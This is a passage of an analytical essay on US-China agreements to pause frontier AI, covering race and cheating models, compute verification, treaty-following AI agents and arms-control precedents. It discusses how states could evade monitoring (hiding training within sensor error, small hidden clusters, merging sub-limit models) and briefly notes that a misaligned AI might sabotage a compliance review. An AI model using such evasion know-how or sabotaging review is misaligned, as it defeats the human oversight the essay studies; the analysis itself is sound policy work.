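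The harm of losing the race affects how sure a government must be that its rival has really paused. It does not affect this limit, because a paused rival cannot win. W may also be larger than it looks because, as a reader of the post pointed out, winning could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

Both Aschenbrenner and the supplement mostly discuss leaders who see the same danger. Suppose instead that two leaders both think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the chance of it at 30% and the other at 3%. The worried leader would keep a pause if the other did, but the other would race against a paused rival. Expecting this, the worried leader would race too. A pause that relies only on fear therefore fails if one leader doubts the danger, or even suspects the other of doubting it. The supplement partly accepts this, conceding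 that a state might be reckless enough to go ahead if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Trump's stance shifted during the autumn, and the strongest Chinese warning came from a party journal. Neither government has publicly shown a settled belief that would put it above the limit. Aschenbrenner is therefore probably right, for now, that a pause without inspections or penalties would fail. But inspections and penalties change what a government can expect from cheating, so his argument does not show that every agreement would fail.

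Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries choose warning signs in advance, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow down when these appear. Leaders could then agree without first settling how great the danger is. A sceptical president could sign because he expected the signs never to appear. If they did appear, however, the prize would be closer, so the temptation to cheat would be greater.

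In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how much winning the race is worth. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. They then lower the 4 to 3, because rivals could steal or sabotage the winner's technology and the winner might lose control of it. A country whose rival holds back then gains nothing by racing. But they warn that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful, and these two are tied, so a leader slightly more confident of victory would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

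### How much safety rivals give up

Competition also affects how carefully each side develops AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

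Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus their enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the teams know nobody's skill, including their own, each sets its safety at the highest possible skill divided by enmity times the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With skill ranging from 0 to 1, the formulas give these results:

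| Teams | Enmity | What teams know about skill | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | Nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's skill | 67% |

The fall to zero shows how simple the model is, so its percentages should not be read as forecasts. The reason for the last result is more useful. Teams cut safety to get ahead when they know they are close together, but teams that know nothing cannot tell whether doing so would help.

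This seems to count against inspections, but Armstrong and colleagues leave out deals and responses to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh include responses and find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A treaty's inspectors should therefore report clearly whether each side is complying, but reveal as little as possible about how good its technology is.

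*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If governments behave similarly, an agreement that freezes China in second place gives it an extra motive to cheat. But the participants had far less at stake than a government would, and they didn't have to consult ministries or generals.

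### When cheating pays

Let G be what a government gains by cheating if nobody catches it in time, and P what it loses if somebody does, both compared with keeping the agreement. Let d be the probability that the other parties detect cheating in time to stop a breakout. Cheating pays while

(1 − d)G > dP

To deter it, d must therefore exceed G/(G + P). If G is 10 and P is 5, d must exceed two thirds.

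| Case | G | P | d must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Penalty four times as large | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| The cheat fears its own AI | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| The cheat expects to dominate the world | 100 | 5 | 95% |

In the third case, the government values a breakout at 10 but thinks it carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 50. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. If the government put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, the expected gain would be negative and it would need no deterring. The last case is close to Aschenbrenner's view, in which the prize is so large that inspectors would have to catch nearly every violation.

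Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same logic to a pause between a leading and a following country. Each country's payoff is 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from an open race. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country resumes development, which restarts the race. The gain from cheating (G) is then 0.7 and the loss if caught (P) is 1.5, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

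At that detection rate, a government that tried to break out anyway, because it misjudged the odds or valued victory more than Gan assumes, would succeed 68% of the time. A country that fears for its survival would therefore want far better detection than it needs to deter a calculating rival.

Deterrence also becomes harder as the pause continues, because both countries keep adding computing power. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. This leaves the leader less time to notice and respond, so it must monitor more intensively. After about 19 months in the example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last almost 32 months.

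Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the direction of the change matters more than the dates. In the example, compute doubles every six months, which matches the fourfold yearly growth that Plan A would allow. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement in the example would fail after 11 months. An agreement that pauses training but lets chips accumulate therefore makes inspectors' work harder every year.

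### Changing the gain and the penalty

Sharing the benefits reduces G. If the winner in the prisoner's dilemma above had to give the loser 3 of its 10 points, the advantage of racing alone would shrink from 2 points to half a point. Because this is less than the shared loss of 1, the game would become a stag hunt. Tan also recommends sharing the prize and making developers liable for the harm they cause.

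The winner would compensate its rival only after winning, when superintelligence might make it strong enough to refuse, and the rival would know this when signing. Benefits that arrive every year are a more convincing reason to comply because a country that cheats loses them at once. In a repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when it brings larger benefits in the meantime and when the final breakthrough is unlikely to come soon. As the breakthrough approaches, a country that cheats has fewer years of benefits to lose.

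Trade is one source of such benefits. Members could get access to advanced chips, each other's markets and AI models that have passed safety tests, and lose that access if they cheated. The United States could offer China a great deal, since it currently withholds the best chips. But it would have to relax some controls before it could threaten to cut off access, and the offer will lose value as China learns to make comparable chips itself.

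Economic sanctions raise P. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat severe sanctions as the baseline for enforcement, but note that few people have proposed anything more concrete. Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, and a government that expects to dominate the world by then may not care. Sanctions therefore work better against a slow build-up of illegal data centres than against the last weeks of a breakout. Members must also be willing to impose them. Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that when everyone benefits from a treaty, each state's incentive to punish violators falls as membership grows.

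The MIRI draft's last resort is cyber or military action. The online supplement argues that the coalition should state clearly that it would use force, so that nobody provokes an attack by miscalculating. It cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the most likely targets of a serious strike over AI would include China and the United States, which do. If a strike would leave the cheat 50 points worse off, but the cheat sees only a 10% chance that anyone would dare launch it, the threat adds just 5 points to P.

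Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that once data centres can withstand sabotage and cyberattacks, missiles would be the only remaining threat to them, and a strike based on a mistaken suspicion could start a nuclear war. But an open race also risks nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is larger, so they do not conclude that deterrence is hopeless.

Threats of force can therefore raise both h and RF, the danger if the agreement fails. In the earlier illustration, RH was 4%, RF 13%, c 1% and h 60%. If a military threat raised h to 70%, signing would be safer than it was without the threat only if RF stayed below 16%. A modest additional chance of nuclear war could raise RF by those three points and cancel the benefit.

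### States outside the agreement

A country that stays out of the treaty gets much of the safety that other countries' restraint provides, and can keep developing AI. Many countries could do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

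Most of those programmes have far too few chips to build a frontier model. As long as this is true, members can keep dangerous development away from most outsiders by controlling chip sales, without persuading them that AI is dangerous. The supplement also relies on pressure, arguing that even a sceptical leader would hesitate if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all said they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives.

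That is plausible for a small country that depends on trade with the coalition, but less so if the outsider is Russia or another nuclear power, or if the coalition's members suspect one another of secretly helping it. Cheaper training methods would also mean more states to watch. Washington and Beijing could begin an agreement without the others, but each would hesitate to stay in it if an outsider were catching up.

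### Companies and officials at home

Governments also have to carry out their promises at home, where companies may resist. OpenAI has argued that rules on copyrighted training material would damage America's prospects in the race against China, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Companies could make the same objection to any domestic limit. An agreement that visibly bound Chinese companies would weaken that argument, though a company could then say that China was cheating.

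Companies are more willing to accept commitments that don't limit how fast they develop AI. On 29 September the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan (2026) predicts in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

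In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under the rule that is best for them as a group. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow down too, but not as much. The companies might therefore welcome a law that binds all of them, but each still has a reason to lobby for exceptions.

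Chinese politics could also make a treaty harder to enforce. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would have independent national regulators enforce a 20-year ban on the most dangerous AI. A red-team exercise, which looked for ways the proposal might fail in China, found that regulators there answer to the party and the state, which may care more about growth or a favoured company than about enforcing the ban.

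Even if a central government wants to comply, local officials can obstruct it. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. A province with a successful AI company might similarly delay inspections or edit safety reports. The company could also use smuggled chips to train several models, each below the legal limit, and then merge them into a stronger one.

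China's civil nuclear industry offers a more hopeful model. International inspectors work there with Chinese agencies that are competent but not independent. A treaty could require similar access and central inspection teams instead of an independent regulator, which China does not have. The party committees inside Chinese technology companies might help if the leadership wanted the treaty to work, but they could help conceal a violation just as efficiently if the leadership changed its mind.

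In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement instead, but the next president can usually drop an executive agreement more easily than a treaty.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Some legal scholars want to build treaty compliance into AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. An agent would compare a planned action with the treaty's text and refuse to act if they conflicted. States could agree in advance on rules for interpreting the treaty, or set up a tribunal for disputes.

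If an agreement banned certain AI research, AI agents constrained to follow it could refuse to design the experiments or write the code. A government planning a breakout would then have to do without much of its automated workforce. Inspectors might also need to see less of a state's secret work if they could confirm that its agents had the right constraints. Such constraints could even support promises to share AI's benefits, which otherwise depend on the winner's goodwill.

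But a government that wants to cheat can run a different agent. Someone would have to verify which systems the government uses, including in secret military facilities, and that nobody has removed the constraint. The proposal also leaves aside agents that private companies deploy, though most frontier research happens in companies. And it requires AI that reliably obeys a text, when the main reason for the treaty is that developers cannot yet guarantee what their systems will do. It may therefore help with an agreement on today's agents, but nobody should count on it to restrain a superintelligence.

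### Whether compliance shows that a treaty works

States comply with most of the treaties they sign, but this may not justify a high estimate of h. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that high compliance may only show that the treaties were shallow. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and may prefer those that require little change.

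Their main opponents were the managerial school, whose leading work is *The New Sovereignty* (1995) by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. Managerialists think states seldom break treaties on purpose, and more often do so because the text is ambiguous or the government lacks the means to do what it promised. They therefore favor clearer rules, technical help and ways to settle disputes, and consider formal penalties almost irrelevant. Other critics of enforcement go further and argue that penalties discourage states from joining and make members treat one another as adversaries.

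Downs replied in 1998 that the need for penalties depends on the incentives states face. States have no reason to break a rule about handling emergencies at sea, because everyone does better when ships follow the same procedure. In a prisoner's dilemma, the threatened penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating. If the managerial school were right, penalties should be no more common in demanding treaties than in easy ones. In a set of environmental agreements, Downs instead found a correlation of 0.74 between depth (how much a treaty demands) and enforcement, where 1 would be a perfect match. This shows that negotiators who ask for more tend to add penalties, but it does not prove that the penalties made states comply.

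An AI treaty would probably produce both unintended and deliberate violations. A government might break a compute limit because a company hid a training run from it, or because nobody had settled whether the treaty allowed a new technique. Inspectors and lawyers could deal with most such cases, and harsh penalties for honest mistakes would give governments a reason to hide them. A deliberate breakout is different because a single success could be irreversible.

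The US-China incident channel is closer to the emergency rules at sea. Each government benefits from hearing about the other's accidents and gives up little by promising to report its own. If both use the channel faithfully for years, they may trust each other more, but neither will have learned whether the other would comply with a halt that meant losing the lead.

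## Checking compliance: chips, data centres and research

In the examples above, inspectors had to catch between a third and 95% of breakout attempts in time to remove the incentive to cheat. The probability d that they would catch an attempt in time depends on what the agreement limits. A government would struggle to hide a data centre with 100,000 chips, but it could more easily hide a dozen researchers with one rack of servers, because they look like any small software company.

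*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, both of which start from a list of chips. Inspectors must confirm that everything a state declares is true and within the rules, and that the state has left nothing out, whether inside a known data centre or at a hidden one.

### Counting the chips

AI chips are easier to count than most things of military value. According to Scher and colleagues, they are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Production depends on very few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at the few chip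 plants could log every new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared site. A party trying to cheat would have to divert chips on the way or build a secret factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider infeasible for frontier chips today. If tracking broke down, the parties could still halt production.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for 100 secret sites of 10,000 chips each, although many of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary smaller companies. A treaty that obliged sellers to open their records would leave fewer chips unaccounted for. Inspectors would also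 need to know where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

Inspectors then have to check that a registered chip stays where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares several ways of doing this for chips that American companies sell abroad. On-site inspection is established but invasive. A live video tour, in which an auditor directs the person with the camera, is somewhat less invasive. The newest method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than 150 km away. Its owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. This method isn't invasive, but it fails if someone copies the chip's cryptographic identity to another machine. The US government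 could try all of these methods on exports now to learn how well they work before anyone signs a treaty.

Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that even an inventory of which chips are available and how often they break down could show a rival how reliable a country's computing base is and how fast the country could mobilise it.

### Confirming what declared chips are doing

Switching chips off is the easiest restriction to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the dependable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. But most proposals let data centres keep running existing models, so inspectors have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same machines.

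Checks could begin with physical inspections, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as deployable now. Inspectors would see the chips, cabling and power supply, and could question staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that such simple techniques would help a lot, especially if inspectors also had AI agents search a company's internal data for possible violations. It suggests that an unapproved training run would be very hard to hide.

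Inspection visits take a great deal of labour, and inspectors can miss what happens between them. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to AMC Insights (2026), a blog at Uppsala University. That averages two or three a year per facility, and an AI training run of a few weeks could start and finish between visits. An AI inspectorate would therefore need staff who stay on site or devices that monitor continuously.

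Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of device:

| Device | What inspectors learn | What a cheat would have to do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Which code and models the chip ran | Tamper with the chip's design or software | Designs that rival states can both trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | The data that chips exchange | Disguise forbidden work as declared work | Suitable taps, and software to analyse what they record |
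| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Hide work within the measurement error | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and secure clusters for rerunning samples |

Some chips already have basic security features, and engineers could fit taps and sensors to existing hardware. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, which is encouraging, but no one has yet tested those answers against a hostile intelligence service.

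Even a small measurement error could hide prohibited training. Suppose sensors at a site with 100,000 H100s can account for its computing to within 5%. The operator could then divert the equivalent of 5,000 chips without causing a detectable discrepancy. By the earlier estimate, 16 H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on training. At the same speed per chip, 5,000 would exceed that limit in a little over two days.

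*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to narrow that gap without a chip that both sides have to trust. The inspecting side records all traffic in and out of the data centre as hashes, short codes computed from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. Inspectors can later pick a period and ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the hashes recorded then. Traffic from a secret training run would have no matching declaration. The method does not show whether the declared work was legal, and it does not help with undeclared sites.

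Judging whether AI work is legal requires examining the models, data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing this inside small computing clusters guarded by both sides, so that only the verdict leaves the cluster.

### Looking for undeclared sites

A state that means to cheat would probably keep its forbidden work out of declared buildings. Satellites are the obvious way to look for hidden sites, since they need no permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually sheds the heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. An image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 detected all the data centres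 above 10 megawatts in its sample but none below that size.

Smaller sites use the same air-cooled units as hospitals and supermarkets. The table also shows how long a hidden cluster of each size would take to reach two proposed limits, at the same speed as before. The first limit comes from the MIRI draft and the second from *A Narrow Path*.

| Hidden H100s | Outward signs | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁷ FLOP |
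|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None; fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 1 day | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very large cooling and power supply | 3 hours | 4 months |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing the looser limit, but hardly at all with the stricter one. A breach of the stricter limit would produce a model no better than those of 2025, so it would not by itself amount to a breakout. The danger comes later, when better training methods allow clusters too small to find to train more capable models. A looser limit is easier to verify but leaves a smaller safety margin if training methods improve unexpectedly.

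Electricity records help in a similar way. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough for inspectors to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the cooperation of the electricity companies, which a cheating government controls or can pressure.

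These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that active concealment could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Their 10-megawatt limit is based on a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

The other three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification are whistleblowers, interviews and spying, all of which are available today. They rely on people, who are harder to conceal than buildings. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a staff of 500 will almost certainly expose it within the year. A staff of 50 has a 39% chance of doing so, and a staff of 10 has about a 10% chance.

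### Checking that banned research has stopped

Research on better training methods leaves the least evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI draft, whose lead author was also Scher, would leave clusters up to twice that size unmonitored, so a team could make such discoveries on equipment it never had to declare.

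Engineers at AI companies report that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint at large scale, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only in big training runs. A secret team would therefore eventually want a large cluster, and under a treaty inspectors would be watching most of those.

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, a well-known company that generally obeys the law, and a rogue academic with few resources. He lists 28 measures against them, in four groups.

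The first group is for finding secret projects. Scher puts whistleblowers at the top and suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Intelligence agencies could watch known experts, look for chip rentals and hiring, or pose as recruiters for an illegal project to see who accepts. International judges could issue search warrants, since researchers tend to write down what they do. Scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool, but Scher includes them because even a weak signal can help investigators decide where to look.

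The second group applies to organisations that declare themselves, such as today's AI companies. Auditors could work there full time, as resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could read all the code and report only suspected violations, so the company would not have to show its secrets to a human. But outside inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A misaligned AI might also sabotage the review. Companies could also register research plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also stop deliberate cheats from claiming that they broke the rules by accident.

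The third group uses the chips that inspectors already monitor. Software could scan requests to AI models, and the models' answers, for signs of forbidden research. Because running a model takes few chips, this gives confidence only if inspectors monitor nearly all clusters. Another check is to review the code of every large training run for unpublished methods. A secret team that had found a better algorithm could then not use it on the big monitored clusters without revealing that the algorithm existed. The review would not prevent the discovery, but it would make the discovery much less valuable.

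The last group would keep the tools of automated research from spreading. For example, one rule would limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data.

Scher thinks the threat of prison would deter much frontier research. He guesses informally that effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that now takes a year would take at least ten. Both the guess and the assumption of proportionality are speculative, but a treaty can slow the field a great deal even if some researchers evade it.

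This assumes that research depends on people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to keep track of. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any staff who might reveal it. Inspectors could ethically monitor AI systems far more closely than people, but only the systems they know about. Secret data centres are therefore the hardest problem on Scher's list, and he is unsure how easy verification would be overall. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start quickly, but most ways of checking what chips are being used for still need research.

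### The case for showing everyone everything

Plan A would require companies to publish their methods, which would also make declared research easier to check. Outsiders could run the same experiments as a company's researchers, although model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would stay protected.

A METR employee makes the case for this on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The employee had spent months working on a report about the danger of losing control of AI at four companies. METR had to send its questions in advance and explain how each one related to that danger. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people cannot read, but not for a detailed description of how the company trained it. Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers. A friend of the employee compared the process to a security audit of a building in which the auditor is not allowed to see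 the blueprints and has to ask "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" For months, only a small group at METR could discuss what the companies had disclosed, and new considerations came up as soon as more people could join the discussion.

With full transparency, outsiders would not need to know in advance what to ask. Rivals' engineers, who have the expertise and the motive, would look for violations. The rules could also be less exact, because many informed people could point out when someone violated their spirit. But companies and the United States would have to give up so much that the author expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors.

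Openness would make checks on declared laboratories much better and cheaper, but it would do little to expose a second laboratory that a government had not declared. That laboratory could also read everything the declared ones published. The approach therefore depends on a nearly complete count of chips.

### How much the methods catch together

No single method needs to be very good if several work independently. Suppose five methods each have a 30% chance of catching a given violation. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they catch it about 83% of the time. That would be enough to deter the government in the previous section's starting example, where the chance of detection, d, had to exceed 67%.

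The calculation fails if the methods tend to miss the same violations. If all five always succeed or fail together, the chance of detection is back at 30%. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the cheat has found a hiding place none of the methods covers, and that otherwise each method has a 50% chance of success. Each method still catches 30% of violations overall, but the five together catch only 58%.

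AI verification has this kind of blind spot. Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification largely independent, but three of them (chip features, network taps and sensors) work only on chips that inspectors know about. Only the other three could detect a hidden site. If each independently caught 30% of violations, together they would catch about 66%, but they would catch fewer if the same small, loyal staff defeated all three.

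Every additional method also brings false alarms. If each of the five wrongly flags 2% of honest sites in a year and inspectors act on any alarm, they would accuse about 96 of every 1,000 honest sites. If they waited until two methods flagged the same site, they would accuse only about four, but would catch 47% of real violations instead of 83%.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. If it leads to a second visit within days, it wastes some time and causes some irritation, so inspectors can act on weaker suspicions. If it leads to sanctions, a resumed race or an attack on a data centre, it could cause the disaster the agreement was supposed to prevent, which raises RF. Daley recommends a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, followed by graduated consequences such as closer inspection or a loss of market access. Such a procedure makes sensitive detectors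 much more useful.

Detection must also come early enough for others to respond. Daley writes that a regime which discovers a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". In the pause that Gan modelled, a follower who started to cheat at once needed 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level, and one who started two years later needed 5.7. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project each month, they find it before it reaches that level in 72% of the early cases and 45% of the later ones. If it then takes three months to confirm the finding and respond, the figures for a response in time drop to 61% and 25%, and the second is below the 32% that deterrence required in Gan's example. An agreement with a slow decision process could therefore stop deterring anyone within two years, even if its inspectors remained just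 as effective.

### When inspection helps the enemy

Even perfect monitoring instruments are useless if governments refuse to let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states spend so much on weapons when agreed limits would leave all of them richer. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by allowing inspections, but the paper argues that inspections also expose its military weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. If the access needed to reassure one side makes the other too vulnerable, no level of inspection suits both, and they make no deal.

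Their model shows how much detection a deal needs. One state can try to arm in secret. In any short period the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. S is the joint benefit of the deal, which the cheat stands to lose, G is how much better off it is newly armed than caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, a deal without inspections can last only if

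[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

If λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1, τ has to be at least 33% when G is 50 and at least 89% when G is 100. Once G exceeds 110, even certain detection isn't enough, because the attempt might succeed before anyone can react and the deal isn't worth enough to outweigh that chance. A government that expects AI to bring it lasting dominance may be in that position.

Inspections raise τ, but they also strengthen the inspecting side in any later conflict, so that side may be tempted to break the deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers had most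 success in limiting large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying. The model leaves out false alarms, so real agreements may be harder to keep than it implies.

Checking compliance with an AI treaty exposes little sensitive information in some cases and a lot in others. Large data centres are visible from space, so listing them in a treaty reveals little. But to check whether a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors may want to know how the chips are connected, how heavily the operator uses them and what the code does. Those facts could help a rival copy the model, sabotage the site or work out which facilities serve the army. Installing a network tap would also put foreign equipment inside one of the country's most sensitive sites.

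Engineers hope to avoid the trade-off by designing devices that report compliance and nothing else, a property Daley calls filterability. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what each device collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited test tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile state.

Daley also doubts that better technology will simply shrink the problem. AI tools that can spot a forbidden run in harmless-looking data can also work out a laboratory's schedule from it, and future tools will extract more from the same stored records. A state that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain and leads it to ask for more. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then present every remaining doubt as proof that verification has failed. How much doubt to tolerate is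 a political decision, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree whether a full nuclear test ban needed three inspections a year or seven.

Daley's argument leaves open the possibility of AI agreements but suggests that a modest one has better prospects. His example is a treaty under which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without any cap on capabilities. Both might accept this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. The country in the lead would have no reason to give warning if it did expect its lead to become permanent.

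### Whether compliant and violating programmes look alike

The trade-off is worst when legal and illegal work happen in the same building and look the same. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how this affects arms control in *Dual Use Deception*. They compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and useful only for missiles, with biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A data centre is as easy to spot as a silo, but as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell whether the work inside is legal.

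Experts disagree about how well limits on frontier AI can be verified. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) of the Hoover Institution argues that these limits are fundamentally harder to enforce than limits on earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, because compliance is harder to verify. Martin and Kelly (2026) contend in the Just Security article *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that they can verify, report and have independently audited.

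Who is right depends on the rule. If the rule limits the size of training runs, an illegal run may use the same type of chip and the same code as a legal one, but it needs more chips or more time, and inspectors can measure both. Martin and Kelly's claim is reasonable for such rules, provided that the limit is high enough that a secret site exceeding it would be conspicuous, and that the monitoring devices get built.

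A ban on research towards superintelligence is harder to check, because the same experiment might improve a medical model or a general one. Discussing his own treaty proposal in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged how hard it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. The use of finished models may be the most difficult case. A data centre in which 10,000 copies of a model answer customers' questions can have the same chips and draw similar power to one in which they design the next model. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to read the work itself, which would also reveal a great deal of other information. Koonin's pessimism is more convincing here, and the more research AI systems do, the more any halt will depend on this kind of check.

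*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* concludes that some of these difficulties may have no technical solution. It suggests reconsidering an idea from the early nuclear age, a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced work. Monitoring would be less invasive, though countries would give up some sovereignty. Inspectors would still have to find any other advanced project, but they would not have to judge its purpose, because its existence would be a violation.

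## What earlier arms control and environmental treaties show

No AI treaty has yet been tested, so the only real evidence about h, the chance that an agreement holds, and d, the chance of catching a breakout in time, comes from treaties on other subjects. Advocates appeal to the same history, and the preamble to the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies cites "the precedent of prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements". The results of earlier treaties vary widely. The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet Union, a founding member, from running the largest germ-weapons programme in history, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, closed down almost an entire branch of the chemical industry.

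### Battleships

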